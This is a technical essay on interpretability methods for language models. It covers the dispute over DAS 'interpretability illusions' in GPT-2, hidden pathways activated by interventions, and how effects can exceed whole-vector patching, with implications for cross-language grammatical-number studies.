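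### The dispute over GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In their task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention in layers 7 and 8 records whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later layers use this to predict the other name. The neurons in layer 8 seemed to contribute little.

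Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction among those neurons. They copied values along this direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders, then measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A 100% reduction means that the average preference is zero.

| What they copied | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
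| All the neurons in layer 8 | −8% |
| Learned direction among those neurons | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

The learned direction had a large effect even though copying all the neurons slightly strengthened the correct preference. Most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Such parts are easy to find because the layer has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and they found an effective direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

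The developers of DAS disagreed. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applies the test in the table's third row to h₃, the neuron that carries the input in the small network. Removing the disconnected part of h₃'s direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Editing with this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct neuron.

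That calculation depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line the vector spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length one. The output then reaches 5, but it also reaches 5 with the misleading axis. Without rescaling, the misleading axis keeps 40% of its effect and h₃ keeps only 20%. The test therefore cannot identify the right axis in the small network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, because the layer there has 768 outputs instead of one.

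Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The learned direction among the neurons made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to a choice, so a component that consistently removes about half of the preference matters.

Both sides expect this geometry to be common, but they disagree about what it means. One could say that layer 8 contains two directions that affect the choice of name but normally cancel, and that the edit changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues find this less plausible, since the cancellation would have to be nearly exact in many layers. They concede that the answer depends partly on which units one takes as basic. For example, rotating the coordinates of the small network turns the misleading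 axis into the neuron that carries the signal. Wu and colleagues see such directions as facts about the network that a method should discover.

The choice of description matters less for deciding whether features are shared. If the effect of an English axis always cancels out when a French sentence changes from singular to plural, the axis does not by itself explain French agreement, even if intervening on the axis can control that agreement.

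### Harmless and harmful departures from natural states

Even copying values between natural examples can produce an unnatural vector. Suppose natural vectors fill a disc with radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports unnatural vectors from DAS, from edits that add an average difference, and from sparse autoencoder reconstructions.

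Many departures from natural activations are harmless. If the change lies entirely along directions that have no effect on later layers, the output does not change. A change may also stay within a range of values that all have the same effect on later layers. For instance, if only the sign of a value matters, replacing +0.9 with +0.2 has no effect, even if no natural sentence combines +0.2 with the other values present.

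A departure is harmful to a claim about the model's ordinary processing if it activates a hidden pathway, one that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues show how this happens in a small network, whose two classes we can relabel as plural and singular. Plural inputs have the vectors (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and singular inputs (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One neuron computes

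ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − v₃ − v₄)

One neuron is 0 for all four inputs. The average plural differs from the average singular by (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first singular input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and raises that neuron to 0.5. The network now classifies the input as plural, but the entire score comes from this neuron, and the two neurons that detect natural plurals are both 0.

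The earlier test in which an English direction for grammatical number changed Spanish verbs could succeed in this way too. Adding a fixed step may activate neurons that Spanish plurals do not, even if the step is as large as the average natural difference.

A hidden pathway may also cause errors only in some contexts. In an extended version of the small network, the same edit gives the intended class when a signal from the context is below 0.75. Above that, the network outputs a third class, which it would output for natural inputs only when the signal is at least 1. An edit can therefore work on every template sentence but fail on other sentences.

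A hidden pathway may not matter to someone who only wants to change French output, as long as it works reliably. But monitoring French text requires knowing what the axis does when the model runs without an edit.

### Planting hidden pathways

Researchers usually do not know which successful edits to a model used a hidden pathway, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added such pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The tasks were English verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she".

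Liu and Chen planted 24 units in each modified model. A unit activates only if its input exceeds the highest value on any test sentence by at least a small margin, so the units do not affect the model's ordinary answers on those sentences, but an edit can still activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the units off and repeated the edit. If the edit no longer produced the expected answer, its success had depended on the planted pathway. They tested about 1.4 million edits in 928 configurations.

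Two common measures of how far an edited vector is from natural ones, taken where the edit occurs, did not reliably identify successes that used the wrong mechanism. Their AUC was only 0.20 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. On the pronoun task, both were below chance in every model, meaning that those edits tended to be closer to natural vectors than successes that did not depend on the planted pathways. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can activate a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change.

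Their method looks at later layers instead:

1. Record the range of each later neuron on natural sentences that lead to the same answer as the edit.
2. Repeat the edit, but force every later neuron to stay within its range.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears.

A large loss means that the answer depended on activity that does not occur in those natural sentences. The AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. Liu and Chen also planted harder pathways that spread their effect over 128 neurons and kept each one within its natural range, so that only the combination of values was unusual. On these, the method scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving the later activity towards similar natural examples before applying the ranges raised the scores to 0.73 to 0.85 in most cases, but no version worked reliably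 on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

DAS was particularly likely to use the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the modified models for the pronoun task, the more easily detected pathways accounted for most of the effect in 81 to 100% of its successes. For verb agreement, where the models' own signal is stronger, the share ranged from under 1% in one GPT-2 setting to 76% in one Qwen setting. When they added a penalty for unnatural activity in GPT-2's later layers, the share on the pronoun task fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

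Liu and Chen planted the hidden pathways themselves, so these results do not show how common such pathways are. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successful edits on verb agreement showed signs of a hidden pathway when DAS was prevented from using its original direction and the one to four directions in which the vectors varied most. The check would have missed nearly all pathways of the harder kind, and it does not cover attention.

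Liu and Chen did not compare languages, but their method could help with such comparisons if the ranges come from the language being tested. Quirke and colleagues found neurons that continue German word sequences only when a German signal is present. A similar neuron might be active in English and inactive in French. If an edit to a French sentence activated it, its activity would fall within ranges calculated from both languages together, and the researcher would miss the pathway they want to detect.

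### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

The GPT-2 table is also puzzling because the learned direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole residual stream, which contains it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this happens.

Let Δ be the difference between the source and base vectors, and let w list how strongly the output score responds to a small change in each coordinate. Copying the whole vector then changes the score by approximately w·Δ. If Δ consists of a part δ along the learned axis and a remainder at right angles to it, the effects add up:

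w·δ + w·(Δ − δ) = w·Δ

This assumes that the later layers are approximately linear over the size of the edit. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder has the opposite effect.

Suppose that singular and plural French sentences differ by (1, 0), and that the plural score responds with strengths w = (1, 4.9). Swapping the projection on the axis (0.775, 0.632) has these effects:

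| Part of the difference | Change in the vector | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole difference | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| Part along the learned axis | (0.6, 0.49) | 3.0 |
| Remainder | (0.4, −0.49) | −2.0 |

French singulars and plurals do not differ on the second coordinate, but the partial swap moves it by 0.49, and the score is very sensitive to that change. Copying the remainder as well moves the coordinate back and cancels the extra effect. The effect of 3.0 is therefore not evidence that the axis isolates number especially well. An axis along the actual difference, (1, 0), would have an effect of 1.0.

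Cross-entropy, the usual training objective for DAS, rewards raising the probability of the target word as far as possible, so it favours the larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this in 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They first edited the final vector before the output, where copying the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the input sentence. DAS exceeded this effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its typical effect was 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model.

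They then changed only the objective, penalising the squared difference between the effect of the edit and the effect of replacing the input. With the same initial directions, the edit's effect now typically ended up within about 3% of the target. Most of the excess had therefore come from the original objective, not from DAS finding a more precise representation.

In six smaller models, DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than copying the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, it changed the output even though copying the whole vector had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these changes were small. Much of DAS's extra effect over copying the whole vector came from changes in attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held later attention weights at their values from before the edit, 58% of the total extra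 effect disappeared, while copying the whole vector kept 90% of its effect.

At these inner locations, an intervention optimized to match the effect of replacing the whole input still overshoots, because one location normally contributes only part of that effect. Optimizing it to match the effect of replacing the whole vector at the same location gives much closer results.

This also weakens the earlier comparison in which DAS had far larger effects than linear probes. On the same benchmark, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the released code swapped the token positions of the base and source sentences, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected the error, the probes came close to the whole-vector scores on those tasks. Probe axes may therefore be more useful for interventions than the original scores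 suggest.

### What transfer between languages can hide

Boguraev and colleagues trained DAS with cross-entropy in their fifteen-language study, so their axes may also have effects larger than those of the whole vector. To first order, an English axis a has an effect in French of

(a·Δ_F) × (w_F·a)

where Δ_F is the difference between the French sentences and w_F is the sensitivity of the French output. Both factors must be nonzero. French singulars and plurals must differ along the English axis, and moving a French vector along it must affect the verb. But one part of the axis might vary with number in French while another part affects the verb, as h₁ and h₂ do in the three-neuron example.

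The study partly protects against this because DAS did not train the English axis on French sentences, so it could not search for dormant directions specific to French. But DAS may have found an axis that strongly affects English output, and that axis may affect French output too.

The study's controls used unrelated words, axes from other constructions, and different verbs. They rule out other mistakes, but a hidden pathway that raised the probability of all plural verbs in French would pass all three.

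In their significance tests, Boguraev and colleagues divided the effect of an axis in another language by its effect in its own language. This prevents an axis from appearing to transfer well only because it has a large effect everywhere. But it does not remove the excess, as this invented example shows:

| Effect | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| English axis in English | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| English axis in French | 1.5 | 1.5 |
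| French effect divided by English effect | 50% | 50% |
| Whole vector in French | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The axis transfers equally well in both models by this measure, but in model 2 nearly all of its effect in French is excess. The study also reports the largest effect across layers for each position, which could favour layers where the excess is large.

The decline in transfer with syntactic distance does not show whether the edit uses a hidden pathway, because axes that overlap less would make the factor a·Δ_F smaller either way. It would still be premature to attribute the study's results to hidden pathways. Liu and Chen found little sign of them in ordinary DAS edits for English agreement, and an edit can have a larger effect than the whole vector even if it works partly through the model's usual mechanism.

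### Safeguards

A comparison with the whole vector should use the language being tested. To test an English axis in French, a researcher would copy the entire vector between the same French sentences, at the same layer and position. If the axis has an effect of 3.0 and the whole vector has an effect of 1.0, the excess of 2.0 is not further evidence that French uses the axis. If the whole vector has no effect, an effect from the axis is not evidence that French uses that location. Tanyel and Ayvaz also recommend copying the vector together with the vector from another part of the sentence, since some information may matter only in combination. Their full check needs at most five edited runs per sentence pair and no training, but it measures only the size of an effect. In the three-neuron example, the English axis and the whole French vector both raise the plural score by 2, so the comparison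 would not reveal that the axis works through the wrong route.

Researchers should copy values from natural sentences in the tested language. In the earlier two-neuron network, the plural neuron computes ReLU(z − 3) in language B, which is always 0 for natural text because z never exceeds 1. Adding 3 to z = 1 would activate this neuron and raise the plural score by 1, which copying a natural value of z could not do. Adding a fixed step or setting an SAE feature far above its usual activation is therefore riskier than copying natural values. Natural values can still form an unnatural combination, so it helps to check the later neurons too. In the three-neuron example, h₂ is 1 after the English edit, although it is 0 in all French text. Holding h₂ at 0 returns the plural score to −1, which removes the entire effect.

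Adding a value along the axis shows that later layers can respond to it, while removing the axis, by replacing every French projection with the French average, tests whether ordinary agreement depends on it. Suppose the plural score in French is y + ReLU(z − 1), where y carries number on another axis and z lies between −1 and 1. Adding 2 to z can raise the score by up to 2, but replacing z with its average changes nothing because French agreement depends only on y. Removal can also mislead. A model that carries number on two axes may still choose the right verb after losing one. In the three-neuron example, removing the English axis from French changes a plural from (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1) and its score from 1 to 0. Singulars also end up at 0, so the scores no longer distinguish number, even though French does not use the axis for agreement. The unnatural value of h₂, here −0.5, is again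 a sign of the problem.

Measuring control features such as tense can help reveal when an intervention works through the wrong pathway. In the two-neuron network, raising z from 1 to 4 in language B increases the plural score by 1 but the past-tense score by 3. The test sentences should also vary in structure and topic, because a hidden pathway may change the output only in certain contexts.
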